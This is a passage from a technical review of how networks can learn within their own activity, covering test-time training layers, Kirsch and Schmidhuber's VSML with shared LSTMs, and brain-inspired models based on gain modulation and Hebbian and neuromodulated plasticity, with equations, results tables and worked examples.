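Evidence from images suggests the opposite. *Vision-TTT* (Kong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that takes a gradient step after every 16 image patches with one that takes a single batch step. The model with repeated steps was more accurate on the ImageNet benchmark at all three model sizes, by 1.2, 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points. Kong and colleagues attribute the gains to the extra steps, but the models that took them were also slightly larger and processed each image in both directions.

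Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, argue that such layers don't really learn their key-value pairs at all. They gave trained LaCT models extra inner gradient steps at test time. The inner loss fell, as it should, but the models' predictions got worse. They also retrained the language model with several changes to the layer:

| Version of LaCT | Perplexity |
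|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 |
| Gradient ascent instead of descent | 16.19 |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 |
| Updates to the last inner layer only | 15.93 |
| Reduced to linear attention | 16.80 |

Gradient ascent increases the inner loss at every step, yet the model did slightly better with it. Reducing the layer to plain linear attention raised perplexity by only 0.37 points compared with the original, and 0.87 compared with the best version. The reduced layer also processed nearly 30 times as many tokens per second once it ran in parallel.

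These results are weaker evidence against gradient-based layers in general than they appear. Extra steps at test time change a computation that the rest of the network was trained to work with, so some loss of quality is expected, as Liu and colleagues explain. The ascent result depends on LaCT's loss, the negative dot product −f(k)ᵀv. Reversing the gradient of that loss is the same as reversing the sign of v, which comes from trained weights that can learn the opposite sign.

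The delta rule doesn't have this symmetry. Suppose a layer takes ascent steps on the squared error and the network compensates by reversing the sign of its values. The update becomes

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I + βkₜkₜᵀ) + βvₜkₜᵀ

The minus sign in the bracket becomes a plus, so the layer amplifies old content instead of erasing it. On the two pairs, w ends at 0.88 instead of 0.72. Both layers that Liu and colleagues tested use the dot product, so their experiment doesn't show that DeltaNet would still work with gradient ascent.

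The paper's more general theorem shows that whenever the last layer of the inner network is linear and has no bias, the network's output can be rewritten as linear attention with altered keys, values and queries. For the delta rule, the altered values are the errors multiplied by the rate. On the two pairs these are 0.2 and 0.26, and 0.2 × 1 + 0.26 × 2 again gives 0.72. The rewriting is correct, but the altered values still contain the error correction, because the second one depends on what the layer stored after the first pair.

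### What training still decides

The gradient step is built into these layers by design, so they provide no evidence that networks learn gradient descent through training. They also don't show that an ordinary LSTM or GRU trained on text would use it. A DeltaNet language model, for example, takes an online gradient step at every token because its architecture includes no other way to write to its state.

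Training chooses everything that goes into the step, including the keys, values, queries, learning rates and gates, but not the update rule itself. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues similarly say that training discovers the inner objectives but not the optimisers. These choices can make error correction almost unnecessary. If the keys are nearly orthogonal, for instance, the delta rule gives almost the same result as a plain sum. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a trained model makes real use of error correction.

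MesaNet offers some evidence, since its solver needs more steps when the keys overlap in complicated ways. Each layer contains several memories, called heads, that work in parallel. In nearly every layer of the trained model, one or two heads had regression problems that became harder as the text went on, while the other heads' problems stayed easy. Limiting all heads to fewer solver steps made predictions worse, particularly late in the text. Training apparently gave a minority of heads a regression problem that a simple sum couldn't solve.

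The inner regression loss measures how well the layer can return a value when it receives the matching key. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a text that contains "Hakuna Matata" and later "Hakuna" again. If the layer has stored "Hakuna" as a key and "Matata" as its value, it can supply "Matata" the second time. A user who provides labelled film reviews instead wants the right label for a new review. The inner loss matches that goal only if training has made the keys represent the reviews and the values their labels. In-context regression has the same requirement in a simpler form, with x as the key and y as the value.

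Results on tasks with worked examples suggest the two goals are at least related. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues gave their billion-weight models 100 examples of scrambled words and their solutions, then a new word to unscramble. DeltaNet got 7.9% right, Gated DeltaNet 8.9% and MesaNet 10.1%, compared with 7.0% for the transformer. Models with better inner solvers also learned better from examples, but all the scores were low, and nobody checked whether the keys and values corresponded to the scrambled words and their solutions.

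A newer kind of TTT layer avoids the mismatch by using the model's final task loss, such as next-token prediction error, as the inner loss. The inner steps then train the state on the same objective as the model itself, although the gradient descent is still built into the layer. Liu and colleagues exclude these end-to-end designs from their analysis.

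## Backpropagation carried out by many small LSTMs

TTT layers with a nonlinear predictor need backpropagation, which their designers build in as a fixed routine. Kirsch and Schmidhuber asked whether a recurrent network could carry out backpropagation in its own activity, using an update rule learned in training. This is harder than in-context regression with a linear predictor, where a gradient step only multiplies the error by the input.

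### Errors that travel backwards

The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit, which computes h = ax and then the output y = bh. With an input x = 1 and a target of 2, and with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the output is 0.5 and the error is 1.5. Before scaling by the learning rate, the gradient step for b is the error times h, which is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. The step for a is 1.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. It is smaller because raising a by one unit raises the output by only 0.5. If b were −0.5, raising a would lower the output, so a would have to decrease.

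The first connection therefore can't work out its own update from its input and the final error. It also needs the value of b, which belongs to another connection. Backpropagation solves this by sending the error back through b, which scales it on the way. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, his doctoral thesis, reduces the procedure to three operations per layer, leaving out the nonlinear functions. With e for the error, η for the learning rate and a prime for quantities on the output side of the layer, they are:

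- forward: x′ⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ
- backward: eᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼe′ⱼ
- update: wᵢⱼ ← wᵢⱼ + η xᵢe′ⱼ

In backpropagation, each weight multiplies a signal in the forward pass and an error in the backward pass, and is then updated using the product of that signal and error. To carry out these steps in its activations, a recurrent network must store each weight w there as a virtual weight and use it in both directions.

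### Too little state for too many weights

A plain recurrent network is poorly suited to this task because its number of trained weights grows with the square of its state size. A one-layer classifier for MNIST, which has 28 × 28-pixel images and ten labels, needs 7,840 virtual weights. A fully connected recurrent network with one unit per virtual weight would have more than 61 million recurrent weights.

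Kirsch and Schmidhuber wanted few trained parameters and a lot of storage. A general learning rule should need few parameters, since the three operations above fit on three lines and apply to a network of any size, but what the rule learns may need a lot of storage. The plain LSTM they used for comparison had only 16 hidden units but between 100,000 and 150,000 trained weights.

### An LSTM in place of each weight

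Their design, Variable Shared Meta Learning (VSML), starts from the layout of an ordinary network and replaces every weight with a tiny LSTM. All the LSTMs share one set of trained parameters, but each has its own state. The LSTM between unit i and unit j updates its state s by

sᵢⱼ ← LSTM(sᵢⱼ, mᵢ, rⱼ)

where m is a message travelling forward and r a message travelling backward. The layer then produces new messages in both directions:

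m′ⱼ = Σᵢ F(sᵢⱼ)

r′ᵢ = Σⱼ B(sᵢⱼ)

F and B are trained linear maps that all the LSTMs also share. The sums run over the same indices as in backpropagation, so m can serve as an activation and r as an error. In the version that Kirsch and Schmidhuber trained from scratch, each message is a list of eight numbers and can carry more than an activation or an error.

For each labelled image, the steps are as follows:

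1. The pixels enter the first layer as forward messages.
2. Each layer updates its states and passes messages on.
3. The forward messages that leave the last layer are the prediction.
4. A routine outside the network compares the prediction with the label and feeds the resulting error into the last layer as a backward message.
5. Further state updates use that error and pass messages back to earlier layers.

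The states store what the network has learned from its examples, while the shared parameters store the learning rule, including how a stored weight acts on a passing signal. The LSTM's gates perform the multiplications this requires. Backpropagation is only one of many learning rules that the parameters could encode.

VSML is still a single recurrent network, with a weight matrix that is mostly zeros and repeats the same small blocks. The one-layer version for MNIST has 7,840 LSTMs with 16 hidden units each. An unconstrained network with the same total number of hidden units would need about 16 billion recurrent weights, even without gates. VSML has about 2,400 trained parameters, which control about 257,200 state variables.

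### Training the LSTMs to copy backpropagation

Kirsch and Schmidhuber first checked whether VSML could run backpropagation at all, by training the LSTMs to imitate it. They call this learning algorithm cloning. They reserved two numbers in each state for a virtual weight w and a bias b. Given an input x and an error e, the LSTM had to produce:

- the output tanh(x)·w + b;
- the changes that backpropagation would make to w and b;
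- the error to send to the previous layer.

The correct values can come from random inputs or from a "shadow" network, an ordinary network that learns by backpropagation while the LSTMs try to match its activations and updates. After this training, the shared parameters stayed fixed, and the LSTMs learned to classify images only by updating their states. Besides MNIST, the two researchers tested them on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing:

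| Virtual network | MNIST | Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 90% | 80% |
| One hidden layer of 32 units | 87% | 76% |

The copied rule worked on images of clothing even though the shadow network had learned from digit images, but ordinary gradient descent did better. Adding a hidden layer normally raises accuracy on these datasets. Here accuracy fell, and the deeper network's loss began to rise again during learning.

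Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that small copying errors accumulate. Suppose every product comes out 10% too small. For a single weight of 0.5 and the pair (1, 2), the output is then 0.45 and the error is 1.55, so the update is 1.395 instead of 1.5, a shortfall of 7%. In the two-layer example, the output is 0.405, and the update for a is 0.646 instead of 0.75, a shortfall of 14%. A constant shortfall would only slow learning, but real copying errors vary with the signal and the weight. Each update also writes its error into the state, where it affects all later steps. The virtual weights may eventually leave the range that the LSTMs encountered during cloning, and the LSTMs' arithmetic is least reliable outside that range.

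Without a hidden layer, cloning on random data for a single step was enough. The deeper network needed a training curriculum. The researchers first matched a shallow network, then trained a deep one with intermediate errors supplied by a correct network, and finally switched to the errors the LSTMs produced themselves.

The LSTMs learned the arithmetic of a single connection, and a program outside them arranged that arithmetic into backpropagation. The program ran the layers in order and then in reverse. It froze the states during the forward pass and kept only w and b after the backward pass. It also averaged these values over 64 images at a time and clipped the states to between −4 and 4. A separate store saved the forward activations for the backward pass, although the states could in principle have held them.

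Even so, this directly supports the first of the three claims in the approximate sense, that backpropagation through a hidden layer can run as recurrent activity with fixed weights. Younger and colleagues had already wired backpropagation into a fixed-weight network by hand. Cloning replaces the hand wiring with training, but the network was trained to reproduce backpropagation's updates, so cloning can't show that a network would find the algorithm by itself.

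### Training without a template

In the second experiment, Kirsch and Schmidhuber removed the template. They used a single layer of LSTMs, started every run from random states and trained the shared parameters only to lower the total prediction loss over 500 MNIST images. They trained with evolution strategies, which try many slightly altered copies of the parameters and move towards those that do better.

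The resulting rule learned MNIST much faster than online gradient descent with a tuned learning rate. It also learned Fashion MNIST, which was not in its meta-training data. A plain LSTM with the same meta-training overfitted heavily and failed to transfer.

The researchers also varied the number of classes and the image size during meta-training, then tested values they had left out, such as ten classes or images of 48 × 48 pixels. Performance stayed about the same. It also held up when they shuffled the pixels or passed the images through a random linear transformation. After meta-training on several image datasets, VSML learned two artificial tasks that had no structure in common with them. One had random inputs with random labels, and the other required predicting the sign of a sum.

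Some of this robustness comes from the architecture. Kirsch points out in his thesis that backpropagation applies the same rule to every weight, works for any number of inputs and outputs, and doesn't depend on their order. VSML has all three properties whatever rule its LSTMs learn, so its success with shuffled pixels isn't evidence that the rule resembles gradient descent. The random transformations are a stronger test of generality because they mix pixels instead of just reordering them.

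Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) later compared VSML with other learners on equal terms in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They meta-trained on MNIST with many random transformations of the images and reassignments of the labels. The table gives the accuracy on the hundredth image of a new task, after 99 labelled ones. Kuzushiji-MNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. Guessing gives about 10% accuracy on every dataset.

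| Learner | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSML | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% |
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% |
| Online gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% |
| Plain LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% |

The plain LSTM did poorly even on MNIST because every test task transformed the digits in a new way. It does better when the test tasks resemble the training tasks. On Omniglot, Kirsch and Schmidhuber found that plain recurrent learners worked well and learned faster than VSML. VSML's general learning rule apparently makes it somewhat slower on familiar kinds of task.

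### Fast association

To find out how the learned rule differed from gradient descent, Kirsch and Schmidhuber presented a sequence of 20 digit images in which each image appeared twice in a row. After almost every mistake, VSML gave the right answer the second time, with high confidence. In eight of the ten pairs, its top answer on the second showing had a probability of at least 0.89. Online gradient descent made many errors and adapted little over the sequence. The researchers tried other learning rates and several steps per image, but gradient descent either still learned much more slowly or forgot earlier examples.

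They therefore describe the learned rule as fast association, different in kind from gradient descent. The associations also improve VSML's predictions for new images, so the rule does more than memorise.

Training arrived at a rule other than gradient descent, which is striking because a gradient step would have been easy to compute. The error that enters the last layer is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, so a routine outside the network has already done the first part of the gradient calculation. With only one layer, each LSTM receives its pixel from one side and this derivative from the other, and their product is the gradient for its virtual weight.

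However, the evidence for a difference in kind is behavioural, because Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared predictions and did not measure how closely the state updates matched the gradient. Fast association also doesn't rule out every form of error correction. A full-strength delta-rule step replaces a stored value at once, and recursive least squares can learn from far fewer examples than plain gradient descent.

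The training objective probably also favoured a fast rule. It summed the losses over 500 images, so a rule that learned quickly at the start had an advantage over one that would do better in the end. When the researchers ran VSML for 12,000 images, its progress flattened and gradient descent overtook it. They call this a short-horizon bias and suggest that weighting the final predictions more heavily could be better when only final accuracy matters.

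A single layer also doesn't test the original problem, since no error has to pass through a hidden layer. Free training might produce something closer to backpropagation if the task required it, but the search would be harder. Kirsch and Schmidhuber report that the outer training is prone to poor local solutions, particularly when more steps separate an input from its feedback, as in deeper networks.

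Another obstacle is the amount of computation VSML requires. An ordinary network with W weights needs on the order of W operations per example, whereas VSML needs on the order of WN² for LSTMs with N hidden units. With N = 16, that is about 256 times as many, and the one-layer version updates its states twice per image. The outer training ran 1,024 altered copies of the parameters on 500 images each for 10,000 rounds, or about five billion image presentations, on 128 graphics cards. Kirsch argues in the thesis that N shouldn't have to grow with the problem, so the relative overhead may matter less for large networks, but nobody has tested this at scale.

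### Later work without the shared LSTMs

Kirsch's next system kept the shared LSTMs and extended them to learning from rewards. The 2022 work on transformers dropped the imposed structure and relied on a large variety of tasks instead.

Kirsch and colleagues generated up to 16 million tasks by transforming the images and permuting the labels of a single dataset. With few tasks, the transformer memorised them and didn't improve as it read examples. With more, it learned to recognise which training task it was facing. It needed at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough model to learn new tasks and even new datasets. Sharing parameters is therefore one way to obtain a general learning procedure, but it isn't necessary.

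The model often took a long time to learn the general procedure. In one run, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Using the same label permutation in part of every training batch removed this plateau. The model first memorised the common permutation and then learned the general procedure.

These experiments also change the explanation for the plain LSTM's failure. Kirsch and colleagues varied the state size in LSTMs, transformers, an LSTM with outer-product memory and a version of VSML without its symmetries. At a given state size, the architectures learned about equally well, although their parameter counts differed markedly. The emphasis in 2021 was on the ratio of state variables to trained weights, but the amount of state now appears to matter more. The plain LSTM in the original comparison had 16 hidden units, so it may have transferred poorly as much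 because it had too little memory as because it had too many weights. These two explanations are hard to separate in a fully connected recurrent network, because doubling the state roughly quadruples the number of recurrent weights.

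## Mechanisms proposed for the brain: gain modulation and gated plasticity

Animals and people often adapt to a new situation within a few trials. Neuroscientists usually attribute learning to synaptic plasticity, lasting changes in the strength of the connections (synapses) between neurons. In one well-studied form, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the order in which two neurons fire determines whether their synapse strengthens or weakens. Subramoney, Bellec and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fast learning without synaptic plasticity in spiking neural networks* that this process needs many repetitions, yet people adjust their arm movements almost immediately when they pick up a load or a tool.

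The contrast between fast behavior and slow synapses isn't absolute, because synapses can sometimes change without repetition. *Engrams of Fast Learning* (Piette, Touboul and Venance, 2020) reviews the lasting neuronal and synaptic changes that accompany learning from a single experience, which may take only a few hundred milliseconds. A change that lasts for weeks may still take time to appear after the experience.

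Proposals for how fast learning could work fall into two kinds. In one, the connections stay fixed, and the neurons' activity or another short-lived property of the neurons stores what the animal has learned. In the other, the connections change during the task, and the network itself controls when and by how much.

### Virtual weights that set the gain

Capone and Falorsi (2026), in *Adaptive behavior with stable synapses*, divide inner learning between two networks whose connections never change. Together the networks have to follow the equations

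e = y* − y

y = w·z

τẇ = e z

where z is a list of features, y* is the target, y is the output and e is the error. The symbol ẇ stands for the rate at which w changes, and τ sets the speed. This is online gradient descent on the squared error, in continuous time.

The update network receives the error and the features and computes their product. A group of neurons accumulates these products, and its activity is w, the list of virtual weights. The output network receives w and the features and computes the prediction. Younger and colleagues described the same circuit for a single connection, but with a loop and a product unit instead of groups of neurons.

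Both networks have to multiply, and Capone and Falorsi propose that neurons do this by gain modulation. A neuron's gain is how steeply its response rises with its input. The pyramidal neurons of the cortex receive some inputs near the cell body (basal inputs) and others on distant branches called apical dendrites. Apical inputs can raise the neuron's gain, so they scale its response to the basal inputs. The model describes the activity h of such a network as

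τₕḣ = φ((b + γPa) ⊙ (Jh + βPa + Rx)) − h

where x is the basal input, a is the apical input, and J, P and R are fixed random matrices. The constant b is the gain without apical input, and β determines how much of the apical input is simply added to the basal one. The important setting is γ. With γ = 1 the apical input multiplies the basal input, and with γ = 0 it can only add to it.

Without recurrence or squashing, and with b and β at zero, each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the apical inputs times a weighted sum of the basal inputs. In the update network, the apical input is the error e and the basal inputs are the features z. With one feature, one unit, and random connection weights of 0.5 for the error and 0.4 for the feature, the unit's activity is 0.2 × e × z. A readout weight of 5 scales this to the required product, e × z. For the pair (1, 2) from the earlier example, the activity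 is 0.4 and the output is 2.

Capone and Falorsi prove that this also works with many features. If the update network has at least as many hidden units as features, its random connections almost always allow a readout that gives exactly e z. The output network's prediction is wᵀAz, where the fixed connections determine the matrix A. The exact gradient step is therefore proportional to e Az, which equals e z only if A is the identity matrix. The proof doesn't account for this difference, but the same random connections also allow a readout that gives e Az. The difference hardly matters in the experiments, because Capone and Falorsi trained the output network to return w·z, which keeps A close to the identity.

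A network without gain modulation has to approximate the product using the curvature of its activation function. Capone and Falorsi trained both kinds of network on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested them on inputs between −1 and 1. With enough units, the gain-modulated network computed the product of five virtual weights and five features with an error of about 10⁻⁷. The other network's error remained several orders of magnitude higher. The number of units the update network needed grew linearly with the number of features when it had gain modulation and quadratically when it did not.

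The model is closely related to the gated layers of Zucchet and colleagues, but it has a separate signal for the current error, so it performs online steps rather than a batch step.

### A gradient rule copied in by training

Capone and Falorsi first ran ordinary gradient descent on some tasks and recorded the features, errors, weights and updates. They then used linear regression to fit readout weights so that the two networks reproduced the recorded computations, and left all other connections random. Like the cloning of backpropagation into small LSTMs, this procedure can show that a network can run a gradient rule, but not that training would find one.

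In the first task, the system had to learn to generate a wave. A random recurrent network of 20 units supplied the features, so there were 20 virtual weights. The update and output networks had 500 units each. Capone and Falorsi prepared these two networks on sine waves of five frequencies between 0.04 and 0.08, then tested them on frequencies between 0.01 and 0.1. During learning, the system received the target wave and its own errors. The researchers then froze the virtual weights and replaced the target with the system's own output, so it had to continue the wave by itself. They report that the system adapted to new targets without any change in the connections.

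The second task gives clearer evidence about gain modulation. In a ten-armed bandit, the learner repeatedly chooses one of ten options and may receive a reward. The virtual weights are scores, which a softmax turns into the probabilities π of choosing each option. The update network had to copy the policy gradient rule

Δw = η r(1ₐ − π)

where r is the reward and 1ₐ is a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If all ten options are equally likely and the chosen one pays 1, a learning rate of 1 raises its score by 0.9 and lowers every other score by 0.1. Without a reward, nothing changes.

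During preparation, the even-numbered options gave a reward with a probability of 95% and the odd-numbered ones with a probability of 5%. At test time, the odd-numbered options were the good ones, and the learning rate was ten times higher. The networks had 100 hidden units, and the recorded data came from a single learning run of 1,000 choices. With gain modulation, the shortfall from the best possible reward after 100 choices was similar to that of the original policy gradient rule. Without it, the shortfall was much larger and never approached zero. Capone and Falorsi tuned both versions separately, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference.

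The gain-modulated networks often needed fewer choices to learn than the rule they had copied, which means the copy was not exact. They approximated the policy gradient, and some of the approximation errors apparently helped them learn.

The navigation tasks had 100 virtual weights. An agent on a square grid knew its position, could move in four directions and had to find a hidden target. After preparation on eight target positions, the gain-modulated system reached eight new ones about as precisely as ordinary policy gradient learning. The version without gain modulation did acceptably on the familiar positions but extremely poorly on the new ones.

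Learning from a delayed reward also requires a memory of earlier actions. The update network had to keep a decaying record, called an eligibility trace, of the product of (1ₐ − π) and the features, and multiply that trace by the reward when it arrived. When Capone and Falorsi removed the update network's recurrent connections, the agent learned the right direction only close to the target.

They repeated the task with a simulated four-legged robot that has 27 state variables and eight motors. However, they had already trained a separate network to walk in each of the four directions. The virtual weights only had to choose a direction, so the inner learning was hardly more difficult than on the grid.

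All these experiments leave open how neurons would hold the virtual weights. In the equations, w changes only when the update network adds something to it, so a stored value never fades. The hand-wired networks of Younger and colleagues needed very precise storage loops, and Capone and Falorsi don't show how a biological circuit would achieve comparable stability.

### Fast learning without a prescribed update

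Other fixed-weight models were not given an inner learning rule. In *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks to imitate a signal and then continue it without a teacher. The networks had 500 to 3,000 neurons, and only the weights to the outputs were trainable. One output was the signal, and the other, called the context, was a number or short list of numbers that identified the target. Both outputs fed back into the network, which also received the difference between its signal and the target.

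Klos and colleagues pretrained the network on a few targets from a family, each with its own context value, and then kept the output weights fixed. When the network received the errors for a new target, its activity changed until its output matched the target. After this short learning phase, they removed the error input and held the context at its recent average, and the network continued to produce the new signal.

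After pretraining on sine waves with periods of 10, 15 and 20 time units, the networks could learn periods between and slightly beyond these values. A harder test used mixtures of two complicated periodic curves as targets. The networks were trained on seven mixtures and then tested on thirteen. With 3,000 neurons and curves built from ten frequencies, the median success rate was close to 90%.

The networks could also learn how a system responds to an external force. They imitated a pendulum of unknown mass while a random force pushed it, then predicted its motion under a regular triangular force, which they could not have done just by replaying the imitated movement.

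Klos and colleagues found that, in the sine-wave task, the error input pushed the network's activity onto a loop similar to the ones it had practised, but with a different context value. Holding the context constant then kept the activity near that loop. The error therefore selected one behavior from a family that the fixed weights already encoded. This is error-driven learning in the broad sense, and Klos and colleagues interpret it as negative feedback. They didn't compare the changes in the context with gradient steps.

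Subramoney and colleagues used more realistic neurons that communicate by brief pulses, called spikes. Such neurons forget their inputs within tens of milliseconds, so the researchers gave some of them a slower memory, called spike-frequency adaptation. A neuron fires when its voltage exceeds a threshold A, which rises after every spike and then falls back:

A(t) = A₀ + βa(t)

a(t + δt) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)s(t)

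Here s is 1 when the neuron fires and 0 otherwise, and ρ determines how slowly the threshold recovers. In the regression task below, recovery times ranged up to three seconds. The share of excitatory neurons that show this kind of adaptation ranges from 20% in the mouse visual cortex to 40% in the human frontal lobe, so the mechanism has a firmer biological basis than a store that never decays.

The researchers meta-trained the connections with backpropagation and then kept them fixed during each new task:

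- In regression, a network of 100 neurons received points from a sine wave of unknown height and phase, along with the correct value for each previous point. Its mean squared error was 0.20, compared with 4.03 for a straight line fitted by linear regression.
- In arm control, the network had to predict the joint angles of a two-part arm with unknown lengths and masses. It received the true angles with a delay of 100 milliseconds and adapted to a new arm within about 600 milliseconds.
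- In a navigation task, 400 neurons learned to return to a hidden goal on the edge of an arena within a two-second episode.
- In a memory task, 300 neurons stored three new patterns of 25 bits after one presentation and completed them from partial cues with 97% accuracy. After an instruction to delete one pattern, accuracy with the remaining patterns was 78%. The network could handle these phases only in the order used in training.

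The straight line is a weak benchmark for regression, since no line can follow a sine wave. The network's response to four examples that happened to lie almost on a line is more informative, because it still predicted a sine wave. Its connections had encoded the family of functions during meta-training. But gradient descent on the height and phase of a sine wave would also produce only sine waves, so this result doesn't show which algorithm the network used. Subramoney and colleagues didn't test whether the changes in the network's state followed a gradient.

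### Connections that change during the task

Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, took the other approach and let connections change while the network runs. Each connection from neuron i to neuron j has a fixed part w and a changeable part H:

xⱼ(t) = tanh(Σᵢ [wᵢⱼ + αᵢⱼHᵢⱼ(t)] xᵢ(t − 1))

Hᵢⱼ(t + 1) = (1 − η)Hᵢⱼ(t) + η xᵢ(t − 1)xⱼ(t)

H, called a Hebbian trace, starts at zero in each task and keeps a fading average of the product of the two neurons' activities. The coefficient α determines how much the trace affects the connection. Ordinary training sets w, α and η across many tasks, after which they stay fixed while H changes.

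Mathematically, H is part of the network's state, like the fast weights in DeltaNet, so a recurrent network with plastic connections can perform inner learning by the same definition as one with fixed connections. The difference matters for biology because the stored numbers represent synapses in the plastic network and the activity of neurons in the fixed one.

This kind of storage is very efficient for memorising patterns. Miconi and colleagues showed networks of 1,001 neurons five new patterns of 1,000 bits each, then presented one of the patterns with half its bits erased for the networks to complete. After about 200 training episodes, the networks got fewer than 1% of the bits wrong.

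LSTMs could not learn this task, so the researchers reduced it to two patterns of 50 bits. An LSTM with 2,050 neurons then solved it imperfectly after about 500,000 episodes, whereas a plastic network with 51 neurons took about 2,000. Researchers had known since the 1980s that Hebbian storage suits this task unusually well, so the advantage won't be as large on every problem.

On Omniglot, the researchers made only the last layer of an image network plastic, which added 320 parameters to about 111,000. After one image from each of five new classes, the network classified 98.3% of further images correctly. MAML, which takes gradient steps on the network's weights, had reached 98.7% with the same type of image layers. In a maze task with rewards, plastic networks did better than ordinary recurrent ones, but only when each connection had its own α.

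### Letting the network gate its own plasticity

In these networks, every coincidence of activity changes the connections, whether or not it is useful. In the brain, chemicals such as dopamine can control plasticity, a process called neuromodulation. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, added this control by replacing the fixed rate η with a signal M(t) that the network computes at every step:

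Hᵢⱼ(t + 1) = clip(Hᵢⱼ(t) + M(t)xᵢ(t − 1)xⱼ(t))

The clip function keeps the trace between −1 and 1. M gates learning. A positive M strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, a negative M weakens them, and M = 0 leaves them unchanged.

A second version takes account of delays. In several animal experiments, dopamine affected synapses that had been active up to about a second earlier. The model first stores recent coincidences in an eligibility trace E, much like the one that Capone and Falorsi used for delayed rewards, and changes the connection only when M arrives:

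Eᵢⱼ(t + 1) = (1 − η)Eᵢⱼ(t) + η xᵢ(t − 1)xⱼ(t)

Hᵢⱼ(t + 1) = clip(Hᵢⱼ(t) + M(t)Eᵢⱼ(t))

In the first test, the network had about 15 trials per episode to learn from rewards which of four random 20-bit cues, shown in pairs, was the target. Both modulated versions learned the task, while plastic networks without modulation and ordinary recurrent networks failed. The modulated networks also did better than the unmodulated plastic network in a maze.

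The researchers then added plasticity to LSTM language models trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The small models all had the same number of trainable parameters:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Small LSTM | 104.26 |
| With plasticity | 103.80 |
| With modulated plasticity | 102.65 |
| With modulated plasticity and eligibility traces | 102.48 |
| Large LSTM | 62.48 |
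| Large LSTM with modulated plasticity | 61.44 |

The gains are small, less than 2% at both sizes. They show that modulated plasticity can help somewhat on ordinary text, but nobody examined whether the connection changes resembled gradient steps.

### When a plasticity rule follows a gradient

A Hebbian write multiplies the input by the receiving neuron's activity, whereas a gradient step multiplies it by the error. Whether the two agree depends on what determines that activity.

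If a teacher sets that activity to the target, and we ignore the squashing function, the product is the target times the input, which is what a batch step adds when the initial predictor is zero. With η = 0.1, the two pairs bring H from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.78, compared with 0.8 for the batch step, because the second update slightly shrinks the first example's contribution. In the pattern task, the experimenters act as the teacher by setting each neuron to the correct bit while the network stores the patterns. The coefficients α scale the step separately for each connection, and a negative α reverses it.

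If the receiving neuron produces its own output, the same Hebbian rule no longer follows the prediction error. With a connection of 0.5 and an input of 1, the output is 0.5. If the target is 2, the error is 1.5 and the connection should strengthen, but if the target is 0, the error is −0.5 and it should weaken. The product of input and output is 0.5 in both cases, because it doesn't contain the target.

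The 2018 networks used a different formula, known as Oja's rule, for the maze and for Omniglot:

Hᵢⱼ(t + 1) = Hᵢⱼ(t) + η xⱼ(t)[xᵢ(t − 1) − xⱼ(t)Hᵢⱼ(t)]

If we treat the output as given, this is a delta-rule step in which the term in square brackets is the error in reconstructing the *input* from the output. The step follows the gradient of a loss that doesn't involve the target. A plasticity rule can therefore be exact gradient descent without directly improving the network's predictions.

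Neuromodulation can supply the missing error. Suppose M equals the prediction error in the example with an output of 0.5 and a target of 2. The write is then 1.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.75, which has the same sign as the gradient step but half its size. If the connection is −0.5 instead, the output is −0.5 and the error is 2.5. The gradient step is then +2.5, but the write is −1.25 because the extra factor xⱼ reverses its sign. A single M also can't represent separate errors for several outputs.

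When a teacher sets the output to the target, M simply weights each example, as the gates do in the gated linear attention that Li and colleagues analysed. The result is a weighted batch step as long as nothing reaches the clipping limits.

For learning from rewards, M can be the reward itself, but the eligibility trace has to contain the quantity used in the policy gradient, which is the input times the difference between the actual choice and its probability. Suppose ten options are equally likely and all give a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. Each choice raises the chosen option's score by 0.9 and lowers the others by 0.1, so over many choices each option's average change is zero. A Hebbian trace that records the choice without subtracting its probability would strengthen every option on average. Miconi and colleagues mention this interference between Hebbian changes and reward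 learning as an unsolved problem in their approach.

Meta-training could in principle produce activities and modulation signals that bring the rule close to a gradient step. But the researchers trained their networks only to perform well and didn't measure the angle between the updates and the gradient. They found that M responded to rewards in a complex way that changed over time, which doesn't suggest a simple error signal.

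### How well the proposals fit the brain

There is good evidence for the individual parts of both proposals. Experiments show that apical inputs can quickly change the gain of pyramidal neurons and that dopamine can gate recent plasticity. Neither finding shows that the brain combines these parts into gradient descent.

The main theoretical argument for virtual weights is that they avoid the locality constraint on synapses. A synapse can directly use only the signals that reach it, such as the activity of the two neurons it connects and the level of a chemical like dopamine. In backpropagation, the update for one connection also depends on the strength of others further along. If neurons represent the weights as activity, they can send those values wherever the calculation needs them.

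Capone and Falorsi illustrate the advantage with a card-sorting task. The learner must choose between a card that matches in colour and one that matches in shape, and the rule sometimes switches. After one failed choice based on colour, the ordinary delta rule lowers only the colour weight, because the shape feature was inactive. Their alternative keeps the sum of the two weights constant, so the same error lowers the colour weight and raises the shape weight. It can switch after a single error, whereas the delta rule stays close to chance at that point.

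The alternative is also a gradient rule, restricted to changes that keep the sum constant. But the comparison changes both the learning rule and where learning is stored. Most of the benefit probably comes from the built-in assumption that exactly one of the two features matters.

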